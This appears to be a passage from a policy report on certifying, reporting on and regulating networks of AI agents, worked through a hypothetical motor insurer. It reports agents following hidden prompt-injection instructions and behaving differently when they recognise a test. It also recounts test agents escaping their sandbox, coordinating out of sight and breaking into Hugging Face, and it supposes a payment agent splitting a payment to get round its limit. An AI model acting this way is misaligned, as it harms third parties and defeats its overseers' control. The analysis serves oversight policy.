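| A small live trial | How some real customers and garages respond | Rare failures and sudden surges |

A system that fails on 1% of claims would still get through 300 independent test claims without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 claims without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but showing that it is no more than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. For a failure that affects the whole calendar, the insurer would have to count simulated days rather than claims, because all the claims on one day belong to the same event.

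### What real exercises have tested

In the best-known joint exercise, governments worked together through the international network of AI safety institutes to test single agents. The network published the results of this exercise, its third, at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account, covering one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by the UK.

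In the Singapore-led part, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated.

The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. These figures don't show how often the agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. The testers ran each combination of model and language once, so a gap of two percentage points was about three tasks.

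Certifiers can learn more from the exercise's findings about grading. Two other models graded the agents' conduct, and people graded it separately. One model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. In one case a model noted that an agent had started a harmful task but recorded the outcome as an outright refusal.

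Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A certifier that uses a model to grade thousands of tests should therefore have people regrade a sample, and should report how often their grades differed from the model's.

Seah and colleagues also found that agents sometimes recognised the simulation. When asked to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number, one agent complied and added advice about using such simulations responsibly. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass and then cause harm once deployed, or fail by doing something it would refuse to do outside a test.

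The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members agreed at a December meeting in San Diego to focus on measurement methods.

An exercise that IMDA describes came closer to testing an interaction. Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that use a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. One agent checked other organisations' chatbots for unsafe answers, so the testers considered what a malicious chatbot could do to it. In some runs, the agent followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted sites would reduce this risk. Another agent, which filled in applications for social assistance, often included unnecessary personal details.

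IMDA also describes a test of data access at City Developments, a Singaporean property company. The consultancy Knovel logged in to seven user accounts with different permissions and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business. It then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The insurer could use the same method to check whether its negotiation agent reveals one garage's prices to another.

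None of these exercises had agents from two companies do business with each other, as the insurer's and garages' agents do. A trade association of insurers could run a useful first exercise of this kind with a few garages and their software makers.

### Deciding what to certify

The insurer should start with a decision that depends on the evidence, such as whether the payment agent may pay up to £5,000 without human approval. It can then list what must be true for that to be safe: the assessment agent is accurate enough, its checker catches most of the remaining errors, and the nightly cap holds even when the other agents send bad requests.

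Next, the insurer matches each of these conditions to someone who can supply evidence. It could ask the assessment agent's vendor for an agent certificate and the test report behind it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would add some confidence that the vendor will manage later changes properly. For the checker and the cap, the insurer needs a test of its own connected system. AIUC calls this deployment-specific assurance, as distinct from certification, which shows only that something meets set criteria. The insurer's own staff can review the system if they didn't build or run the agents and know enough to challenge those who did.

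For the garages, testing each of the four quoting products once would be cheaper than 200 separate certificates, though the insurer would still have to check how individual garages had configured the products. The insurer can't certify customers' agents, but it can have an independent tester attack its web form.

The insurer then writes down exactly what the evidence covers, which AIUC calls the operating envelope. It might read: "Pays motor claims of up to £5,000 each and £200,000 a night, into accounts in the claimant's name, on quotes from four named products." If the insurer later adds home insurance claims, the old evidence doesn't cover them. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of freedom to choose a flattering scope.

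### How long a certificate should last

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with yearly audits in between. AIUC-1 involves an annual audit and technical tests every quarter. The difference is reasonable because a company's policies usually change more slowly than its models.

Evidence about a composed system should probably expire after a year or at the first major change, whichever comes sooner. If the insurer's five agents and the four quoting products each change once a quarter, the network changes 36 times a year. That is about once every ten days, which is more often than anyone would repeat the full joint test.

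AIUC's solution is to retest only what a change affects, provided the firm can show that the rest is unaffected. That is hard to show when a change to one agent can alter what another does. The insurer could run the same short joint test, perhaps a simulated busy day, after every change in addition to the targeted tests.

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model inside the assessment agent | The agent's accuracy and the checker's miss rate on its new errors |
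| Tool or permission | The payment agent gains the power to issue refunds | The limits on refunds, and every route by which another agent could request one |
| Partner | A fifth quoting product joins the network | The full joint test, including a surge in claims |
| Instructions | The insurer tells the negotiation agent to put speed first | The joint test, with attention to repeated bookings |
| Scale | The insurer takes over a rival with 100,000 drivers | Nightly caps, staff workloads and the calendar |

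Guidance conflicts on how closely to review changes to an agent's instructions. IMDA gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change that needs only a light review, while AIUC lists system prompt changes among those that should trigger reassessment. The flour loop supports AIUC's view, because the bakery's agent over-ordered after someone told it that its first priority was never to run out. A change that gives an agent a new priority should therefore go through a joint test, though a spelling correction can be approved quickly.

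Reassessment also depends on the insurer knowing something has changed. Its contracts should require the vendor and the makers of the quoting products to tell it about new models and tools. It could also run 50 old claims with known answers through the system every night. A sudden change in the results would suggest that a supplier had updated something without telling it.

### Who creates the demand

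Large buyers are the most immediate source of demand for certificates. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 certification. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends it to companies whose customers or procurement teams want proof that they govern their AI, and to firms in regulated industries such as insurance.

The insurer could accept quotes only from products that have passed a joint test. The four makers would have a strong reason to take part if they stood to lose 200 garages' business. But a maker that had to satisfy ten insurers' different tests might raise its prices or leave the market. AIUC suggests pooled assurance, in which several buyers rely on one assessment of a supplier. This would save money, but a mistake in the shared assessment would mislead every buyer.

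As in the flour case, buyers also have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect outsiders.

Insurers of AI agents have a different reason to ask for evidence, since they pay when a covered agent causes a loss. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first to hold an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. An insurer could offer cheaper or broader cover to firms with good test results and refuse to cover those that can't stop an agent quickly.

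An underwriter also has reason to worry about shared models. If it covers fifty garages that use the same quoting product, one bad update could bring it fifty claims. AIUC recommends that institutions and authorities count how many firms depend on a common model or platform, a figure that few firms would collect themselves. But if an underwriter's policy limit is £1 million and a failure could cost the public £10 million, it has no financial reason to prevent the other £9 million of harm.

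Liability strengthens both kinds of demand, because firms that expect to pay for harm have more reason to test and insure. Their reason to get certified is less direct. In an English negligence case, a certificate might help a company show that it took reasonable care. Under the EU's new product liability rules, having taken care is not a defence, though test results might help a maker argue that its product wasn't defective. A certificate could also hurt a company's case if the tool that failed was outside its scope, because the claimant's lawyer would ask why the company had left that tool out.

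### Whether certificates reduce harm

Critics of AIUC-1 object mainly to its structure. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security specialist Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that issued them.

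AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the securities they rated. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers. It also applies only to harm that the policies cover, so a certified agent that treats claimants rudely, or harms people who never sue, might cost AIUC nothing.

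In its submission, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and didn't ask the Financial Stability Board to prescribe any particular certificate. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". This is the same checker problem that arises with agents. If every certifier uses the same test questions and grading model, ten certificates may provide little more information than one.

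There is little evidence yet on whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones, because the first insurance policy linked to AIUC-1 is less than a year old and there has been little time to collect data on losses. Evidence from older certificates is mixed. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, though some of that difference may arise because careful organisations are more likely to apply. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were apparently too weak to keep them out.

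A certificate is more credible when it is hard for a bad agent to get. An insurer can judge this partly by asking how many applicants failed and what they had to fix. A report that lists faults and retests is better evidence than the certificate alone.

The insurer could also collect its own evidence when it introduces the joint test, by applying the requirement to 100 randomly chosen garages first and comparing their quoting errors with those of the other 100 over six months. This would work well for mistakes such as a £9,000 quote for a car door, but badly for booking loops, because all 200 garages share one calendar and a fault in one group would affect the other. To measure booking loops, the insurer would have to give each group its own calendar during the trial.

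## Reporting incidents and sharing information

Tests and trials will miss some faults. When a fault reaches customers, the insurer may have to report it to a regulator, warn the people affected, alert other firms that could have the same fault, and explain itself in public. Firms can confuse these four tasks because a single press release may seem to do them all.

A report to an authority gives the facts to someone with the power to act, for example by ordering the insurer to stop automatic payments. A warning to the people affected lets them protect themselves, so it should arrive quickly, even before anyone knows the cause. Sharing information among firms helps those the fault hasn't reached. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes sharing as a continuing exchange for learning and prevention,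 whereas a report is a formal notice to a designated government body. Public disclosure reaches people the firm can't identify and lets outsiders check the firm's account.

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first work out what decisions an incident report will inform, because those decisions determine when they need it and what it should contain. An official who might stop payments that night needs three lines within hours, while one who wants to know why the fault arose gains little from a form filled in during the emergency.

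### A faulty quote reaches 180 drivers

Suppose fifty of the insurer's garages rent the same quoting product, and its maker sends out an update at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. The new version attaches each quote to the case number of a different open claim. The prices look normal, so the negotiation agent accepts the quotes and writes them into the claim files. The intake agent then emails 180 drivers a quote showing somebody else's name, address and registration number. Thirty of these drivers live in Ireland. The payment agent pays 110 drivers who had asked for cash instead of a repair, and most of them get the wrong amount.

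The payments total £165,000, which is below the insurer's nightly cap of £200,000. Each is below £5,000 and goes to an account in the claimant's name, so none of the insurer's limits stops them. At nine o'clock, after several phone calls, a claims handler confirms what has happened. The insurer stops the payment agent and saves the logs.

Data protection law applies even when nobody attacked the system. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, and that the law has never required a human to have caused it. The reporting deadline runs from the moment the firm becomes aware of the breach, and the firm can send further details later.

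| Law | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU GDPR | Controller tells the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | UK and Irish authorities, by 9:00 on Friday |
| UK and EU GDPR | Controller tells the people affected | High risk to those people | Without undue delay | Possibly required; sensible in any case |
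| FCA and PRA rules | Firm tells its regulators | Several, including possible serious harm to customers | Immediately | A call to both on Tuesday |
| DORA | Financial firm tells its national regulator | Major technology incident | 4 hours from classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update 72 hours after the first notice; a final report one month after the update | Central Bank of Ireland, if the incident is major |
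| NIS2 | Covered organisation tells the national cyber response team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, both from awareness; a final report within a month | Insurer probably outside the law |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells the national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, both from awareness; a final report 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the second notice for an incident | The quoting product's maker, if the fault counts as a security incident |
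| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider tells the national market surveillance authority | Serious incident | At most 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not yet in force, and motor claims are probably not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model's maker tells the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Unlikely, since the model did not cause the fault |

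Under DORA, the Irish business must first decide whether the incident is major. It considers whether the incident affected a critical service and whether the effects crossed certain thresholds, such as a cost above €100,000, a tenth of the service's customers affected, or a harmful loss of data. An incident affecting thirty drivers might not qualify. If staff decide at 3 p.m. on Tuesday that it does, they have until 7 p.m. that day to send the first notice.

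Warning the drivers is more urgent than sending the authorities a full report. The warning should tell drivers which of their details went to a stranger, ask them to delete the quote they received, and advise them to distrust any caller who uses those details to ask for money. Drivers who were overpaid also need to know before they spend the money.

### What nobody has to report

The fifty garages probably send quotes to other insurers too, whose files now contain the same errors. None of the laws in the table requires the first insurer to warn the others. The maker of the quoting product must tell affected users about a severe security incident, but it could argue that a wrong case number is an ordinary software bug.

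If the quotes had contained no personal data, the wrong payments would have triggered very few of these duties. The insurer would still have had to consider the FCA's broad rule, and DORA might have applied to a larger loss in Ireland. The loop of unused repair bookings would be even harder to classify, because no system failed. The bakery and the flour wholesaler would probably have nobody to report to.

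Reporting rules also leave a gap for near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. If a clerk had noticed the wrong case numbers at ten past two and stopped the emails, the insurer would have learned almost as much about the fault but generally would not have had to report it. NIS2 defines near-misses but makes reporting them voluntary.

Even when several firms report, each describes only its own part. The insurer's report would cover the emails and the maker's would cover the update, with no common reference number to connect them. The insurer can help by naming the product and its version in every report. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an American attempt to make such connections, but for attacks rather than faults.

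### Deadlines for the largest developers

California gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery. The state will get reports early enough to help with the response, but they may not yet explain the cause.

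California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The insurer's misdirected emails fall far short of this definition, and the insurer isn't a frontier developer. But the state also accepts reports from the public, so a deployer that saw a model do something much worse could report it.

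### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

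Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had told law enforcement and would contact any affected parties as required, and advised users to replace their access credentials. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the source (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI also told a product's maker about a security flaw its agents had found in the product, and began notifying other services where the agents had used people's accounts (OpenAI, 2026).

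Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the activity. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered it, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that the company was unaware until Hugging Face's announcement. HSF Kramer gives the same account as ITPro. This matters because most reporting deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests.

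Hugging Face hired forensic specialists to investigate, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done on both companies' networks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) criticises OpenAI's report for leaving some matters undisclosed. OpenAI could redact METR's report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

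Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small research groups instead of established security firms. This is only partly fair to OpenAI, since CrowdStrike, an established firm, was also involved. A bigger weakness is that METR and CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's consent, whereas an official air-accident investigator can demand evidence. METR itself wants independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

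Governments responded with guidance, enquiries and a lawsuit. In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their joint practices, after Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Johnson says many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which would mean the public has heard about very few of them.

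The UK's Information Commission told Reuters on 3 August that it was monitoring developments closely, and Muvija M also reported that EU regulators were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. By October the Commission had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (2026) quotes an official's view that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

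It is less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the break-in as an AI incident. Nobody was injured, so California's definition would apply only if the agents' conduct met its test for deception. HSF Kramer wrote in July that the EU AI Act's duty on model makers to report incidents might apply, depending on consequences that investigators were still establishing.

### Control incidents and near-misses

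The joint paper from NIST, NSA and CISA divides its ten voluntary practices into five stages, from preparation to reporting. The three practices in the reporting stage are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. This order makes sense during an emergency because the affected parties can still limit the damage. The paper also recommends that a company prepare for reporting by having a severity scale for incidents and near-misses, holding drills that include reporting, and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report what the company's agents have done.

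Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use, agents' actions in a control incident must breach the operator's policies or controls, be significant, and be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

A control incident is caused by an agent, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The July break-in was both, but an agent can also cause a control incident without any failure of computer security, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders without permission or moving machinery when it shouldn't.

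| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| The insurer's payment agent splits a £9,000 payment in two to get around its £5,000 limit | Yes, if nobody told it to | Probably not |
| Hidden text in a claim makes the intake agent send a customer's file to a fraudster | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| The payment agent tries to exceed its limit, but an ordinary program blocks it | Near-miss | Probably not |
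| The faulty update sends 180 quotes to the wrong drivers | Probably not, because the agents followed their instructions | Arguably, because private data leaked |

The last row is awkward for the insurer because its failure, which spread through several agents and harmed 180 people, probably falls outside the main American definition of an agent incident, since no agent misbehaved. The emails arguably broke an implicit policy on customers' data, but the insurer had instructed the intake agent to send each quote to the driver named in the case.

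Another criticism comes from the security specialist Ariel Parnes (2026), who considers victims "dangerously exposed" under the guidance in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* There are good reasons to agree, since the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and although they may also apply to deployers, victims often do none of these things.

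Hugging Face's experience shows what a victim might need. For five days, the company had no confirmation of whose agents had attacked it. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The safety filters on commercial AI models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run an openly available model on its own servers, which a small business such as a garage would be unlikely to manage.

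A police report may not help a victim much. HSF Kramer point out that the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to have acted with knowledge and intent, and nobody has tested how this applies when an agent chose the target. A claim for compensation would be conceptually simpler, but the victim would need evidence of who ran the agent and what it did.

The channel the agencies recommend for outside reports would help victims. NIST can't order a developer to hand over logs or pay compensation, but a legislature could require whoever runs an agent to tell victims within a day of discovering the harm and to preserve the evidence they need. How to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists this among its topics for future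 work.

### Where firms can share what they learn

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but it had no good channel for warning other airlines.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the authority that could punish them. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. An analyst may phone for details, then removes anything that identifies the reporter and adds the report to a public database. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, but this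 protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

AI has no equivalent scheme, and copying this one would require changes. An agent has no licence to protect and may not detect its own mistakes, so reports would have to come from people who notice problems, such as the claims handler who took the phone calls. They would want protection from their employers as well as from the regulator.

| Arrangement | Status | Who can take part | Are deployers included? |
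|---|---|---|---|
| Sector information-sharing centres, such as FS-ISAC for finance | Operating; FS-ISAC since 1999 | Mainly firms in the sector | Yes, if they belong to the sector |
| NASA's aviation reporting scheme | Operating since 1976 | People who work in aviation | Aviation only |
| AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Proposed in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Meant to serve critical infrastructure sectors | Probably, in those sectors |
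| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | Developers of frontier models that meet its criteria | No, unless they also develop such models |
| OECD common reporting framework | Published in February 2025 | Any government or organisation can use it | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Public since 2020 | Anyone can submit an incident | Yes |

FS-ISAC would be the easiest of these for the insurer to join. It passes on warnings about attacks, with details such as a fraudster's web address, so members can block the address before the fraudster reaches them. It is less suited to faults that involve no attacker, and most of the 200 garages couldn't join.

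Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If members discovered that a model tends to ignore spending limits, an insurer would depend on one of them to warn it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common form for reporting AI incidents but not a place to submit it. Seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from "one or more" AI systems. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it will include the July break-in but probably not a jammed repair calendar.

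The insurer, its garages and the makers of the quoting products therefore share no suitable body. Their trade associations could ask a university to run a small near-miss scheme. On Tuesday morning, the scheme might have sent this warning: "Product B, version 4.2, attaches quotes to the wrong case numbers. Reject any quote whose registration number doesn't match the claim."

### Why firms keep quiet, and possible remedies

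A firm that describes its own mistake gives claimants something to quote in court. Lawyers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report, even if the two were unrelated. One remedy is to give sharing legal protection. A 2015 US law shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, though Congress let it lapse in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily. That law might not cover a fault like the one in Product B, because no attack was involved. A new law could protect sharing but not the mistake itself, so that an injured driver could still sue and prove the fault from the original logs.

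Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a useful warning can leave out most of them. The warning about Product B omits the agents' instructions, the model details and the customer's name. Information-sharing groups also label messages by how widely they may be shared. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their joint paper TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone pass it on, while stricter labels limit a message to one organisation or to named people. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law.

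Competition law can restrict information sharing between rival firms. If ten insurers exchanged their average quotes for a bumper to look for errors, they could also use the figures to coordinate prices. They should therefore send any prices to an independent analyst, who would tell them only whether a product has a fault. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts sharing about cyber threats from competition law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial firms exchange such information within trusted groups but requires them to follow competition rules.

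Inconsistent definitions may be the hardest obstacle to remove. What happened at the insurer was a personal data breach, perhaps a major incident under DORA, and probably not a control incident. American companies face the same difficulty at home. Healey cites a government count of 22 federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, of which only three accept another agency's form. Another federal reporting rule, for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law, was still pending in September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

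The OECD's form is one remedy. The European Commission proposed another in November 2025, a single EU portal through which a firm could send one report to several authorities. Healey doubts that such efforts can succeed until governments know what they want the information for. A short common section on what happened, when, and which products and versions were involved would be a partial solution. Each authority would add only the questions it needs for its own decisions. The common section would be enough for an analyst to match the insurer's report to one from another insurer using the same quoting product.

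## Settling overlaps and gaps between authorities

A common form would help authorities match two reports of the same fault, but they would still have to work out which of them should act. At least six authorities have some power over the insurer's claims system. In Britain they are the FCA, the PRA, the CMA and the Information Commission, and in Ireland the central bank and the data protection authority. Each enforces its own laws, and none is responsible for how the whole system behaves.

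### Four coordination problems

Companies face duplicate duties when several authorities require the same thing. An insurer that leaks a customer's file has to explain the leak to both the Information Commission and the FCA, on different forms. Wilton Park's *Enhancing international cooperation on cyber regulation* (2026), which introduces a dialogue on the problem, says small companies suffer most when cyber rules also differ between countries.

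Duties conflict when obeying one authority makes it harder to satisfy another. In 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting the cookies that advertising companies use to follow people between websites. The plan was good for privacy, but the CMA feared that it would weaken Google's rivals in advertising. Google made binding commitments to the CMA in 2022, later dropped the plan, and was free of the commitments by the end of 2025. The insurer has a milder conflict over its logs. The FCA may want years of records to check how the insurer treated customers, while data protection law forbids keeping more personal data than necessary. The insurer can often satisfy both by replacing names with codes.

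Some interactions fall outside every authority's remit, as with the flour loop and the empty repair slots. Public services may have a similar gap. In November, Loosemore knew of no published government position on how people's agents may use public services (*Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

Each authority may also see only part of a failure. In the 2010 flash crash, the selling began in futures, which one US agency regulates, and spread to shares, which another regulates. If repair quotes rose across Britain, the FCA and the CMA would each have part of the evidence, but only the makers of the quoting products would know how their agents set prices.

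### The UK's forum of regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the UK's main attempt to settle overlaps and gaps between regulators without a new law. The CMA, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, launched it in July 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The four members share the cost equally, and their chief executives take turns as chair (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). The forum has about 20 staff.

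The DRCF's foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, explores how agents might develop and is not a statement of policy. Lewis Silkin thought it proposed too little. Its main example is a retailer's assistant that recommends products, arranges deliveries, issues refunds and works with other agents on prices and supplies. The Information Commission might examine automated decisions about credit or discounts, and the FCA might get involved if the assistant recommended insurance. The CMA could look at refunds, unfair terms and any exchange of sensitive information with competitors.

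Ofcom's role is easier to miss. If the assistant searches several websites for a customer, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. The retailer would then have to assess the risk of showing users illegal content, or content that harms children. Similarly, an insurer whose agent searched hire companies' websites for a driver's replacement car might have to consult Ofcom's rules.

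The four regulators also warn that harm can come from a network of agents that each seem harmless, and that agents might develop hidden ways to communicate. As agents combine data from several organisations, it may become harder to establish who is responsible for the data, and customers may not know where to complain. An agent can also compare offers, accept terms and pay almost instantly, which leaves the customer no time to object.

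The regulators suggest mapping such systems and see a possible role for "transparency agents" that would record transactions between other agents. Some firms told the regulators that monitoring every step was impractical and that they should concentrate on results. Monitoring results would help the FCA discover that drivers were getting too little money, but it would not show which agent to fix.

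The regulators maintain that existing law covers agents. In April, the forum said agents were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Both can be true, because a law can apply to an agent even if the regulator has no good way to find out what the agent did.

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the four members' joint statement of 30 October, covers personal agents, such as one a policyholder might use to file a claim. It sets out each regulator's current work, how existing law applies and how the regulators will collaborate as more people use these agents.

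On 16 November the forum's members wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The letter (DRCF, 2026) updates ministers on the joint work and sets out what the regulators expect of firms launching personal agents. Loosemore quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". If a company tells only the CMA about a new agent, the FCA finds out later that the agent also moves money.

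### The forum's limits and results

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) can pool research, publish joint explanations and help companies with questions that involve several regulators. It isn't a separate legal entity, and it can't make rules, punish companies or direct its members. Its *Call for Views* (2025) treated anything a company submitted about agents as submitted to all four member regulators. Companies only had to write once, but a company that described a doubtful practice also disclosed it to the bodies that could fine it.

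In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended putting the forum on a statutory footing, with power to resolve conflicts between its members. Rijo reports that the government refused, arguing that a body able to direct regulators might confuse their independence and accountability. That concern is reasonable, because if the forum told the FCA to drop a case and customers then lost money, Parliament would not know which body to blame. But without such a power, regulators that disagree can only keep talking or leave the dispute to ministers or the courts.

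The forum also leaves out some of the insurer's regulators. The PRA, which supervises the insurer's important outsourcing contracts, is not a member, and neither are the two Irish authorities.

The forum's most public test came on 24 November, when Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. According to CMA (2026), Meta had told the CMA about its plans and, after several weeks of talks, changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA prepared for the launch with the forum's other members, and the four regulators set up a single form for people to report their experience of Muse or any other agent. The FCA also published its expectations for agents on the day of the launch. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reported that the FCA could act against companies that provide regulated services without approval.

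This is good evidence that the regulators can prepare for a launch together, but weaker evidence that they needed the forum to do so, because the CMA enforces consumer law itself and could have held the same talks alone. The shared form should help the regulators see more of each failure, provided somebody compares the reports. One person might report a missing payment and another a privacy breach when the same faulty update caused both.

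The forum has also piloted joint informal advice for companies, which it reviewed in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (DRCF, 2025). A later series of events and discussions focused on agents. In April the forum's chief executive, Kate Jones, wrote that the series had achieved its aim of connecting innovators with regulators (DRCF, 2026). An outside evaluation would be more convincing, and could measure how long joint answers take, how often two members give a company conflicting advice, and how many complaints lead to action by a regulator other than the one that first received them.

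### Five ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for separate regulators to extend their own rules to AI. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, two British ministers, Kendall and Kyle, asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. This approach can start immediately and uses what each regulator already knows. The FCA, for example, understands how an insurer should handle a claim. However, all 19 plans could omit the same interaction between AI agents.

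Regulators can also reach the limits of the laws they enforce. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the Information Commission acknowledged technical difficulties in reconciling data protection law with how companies train large models, and took the matter to the government.

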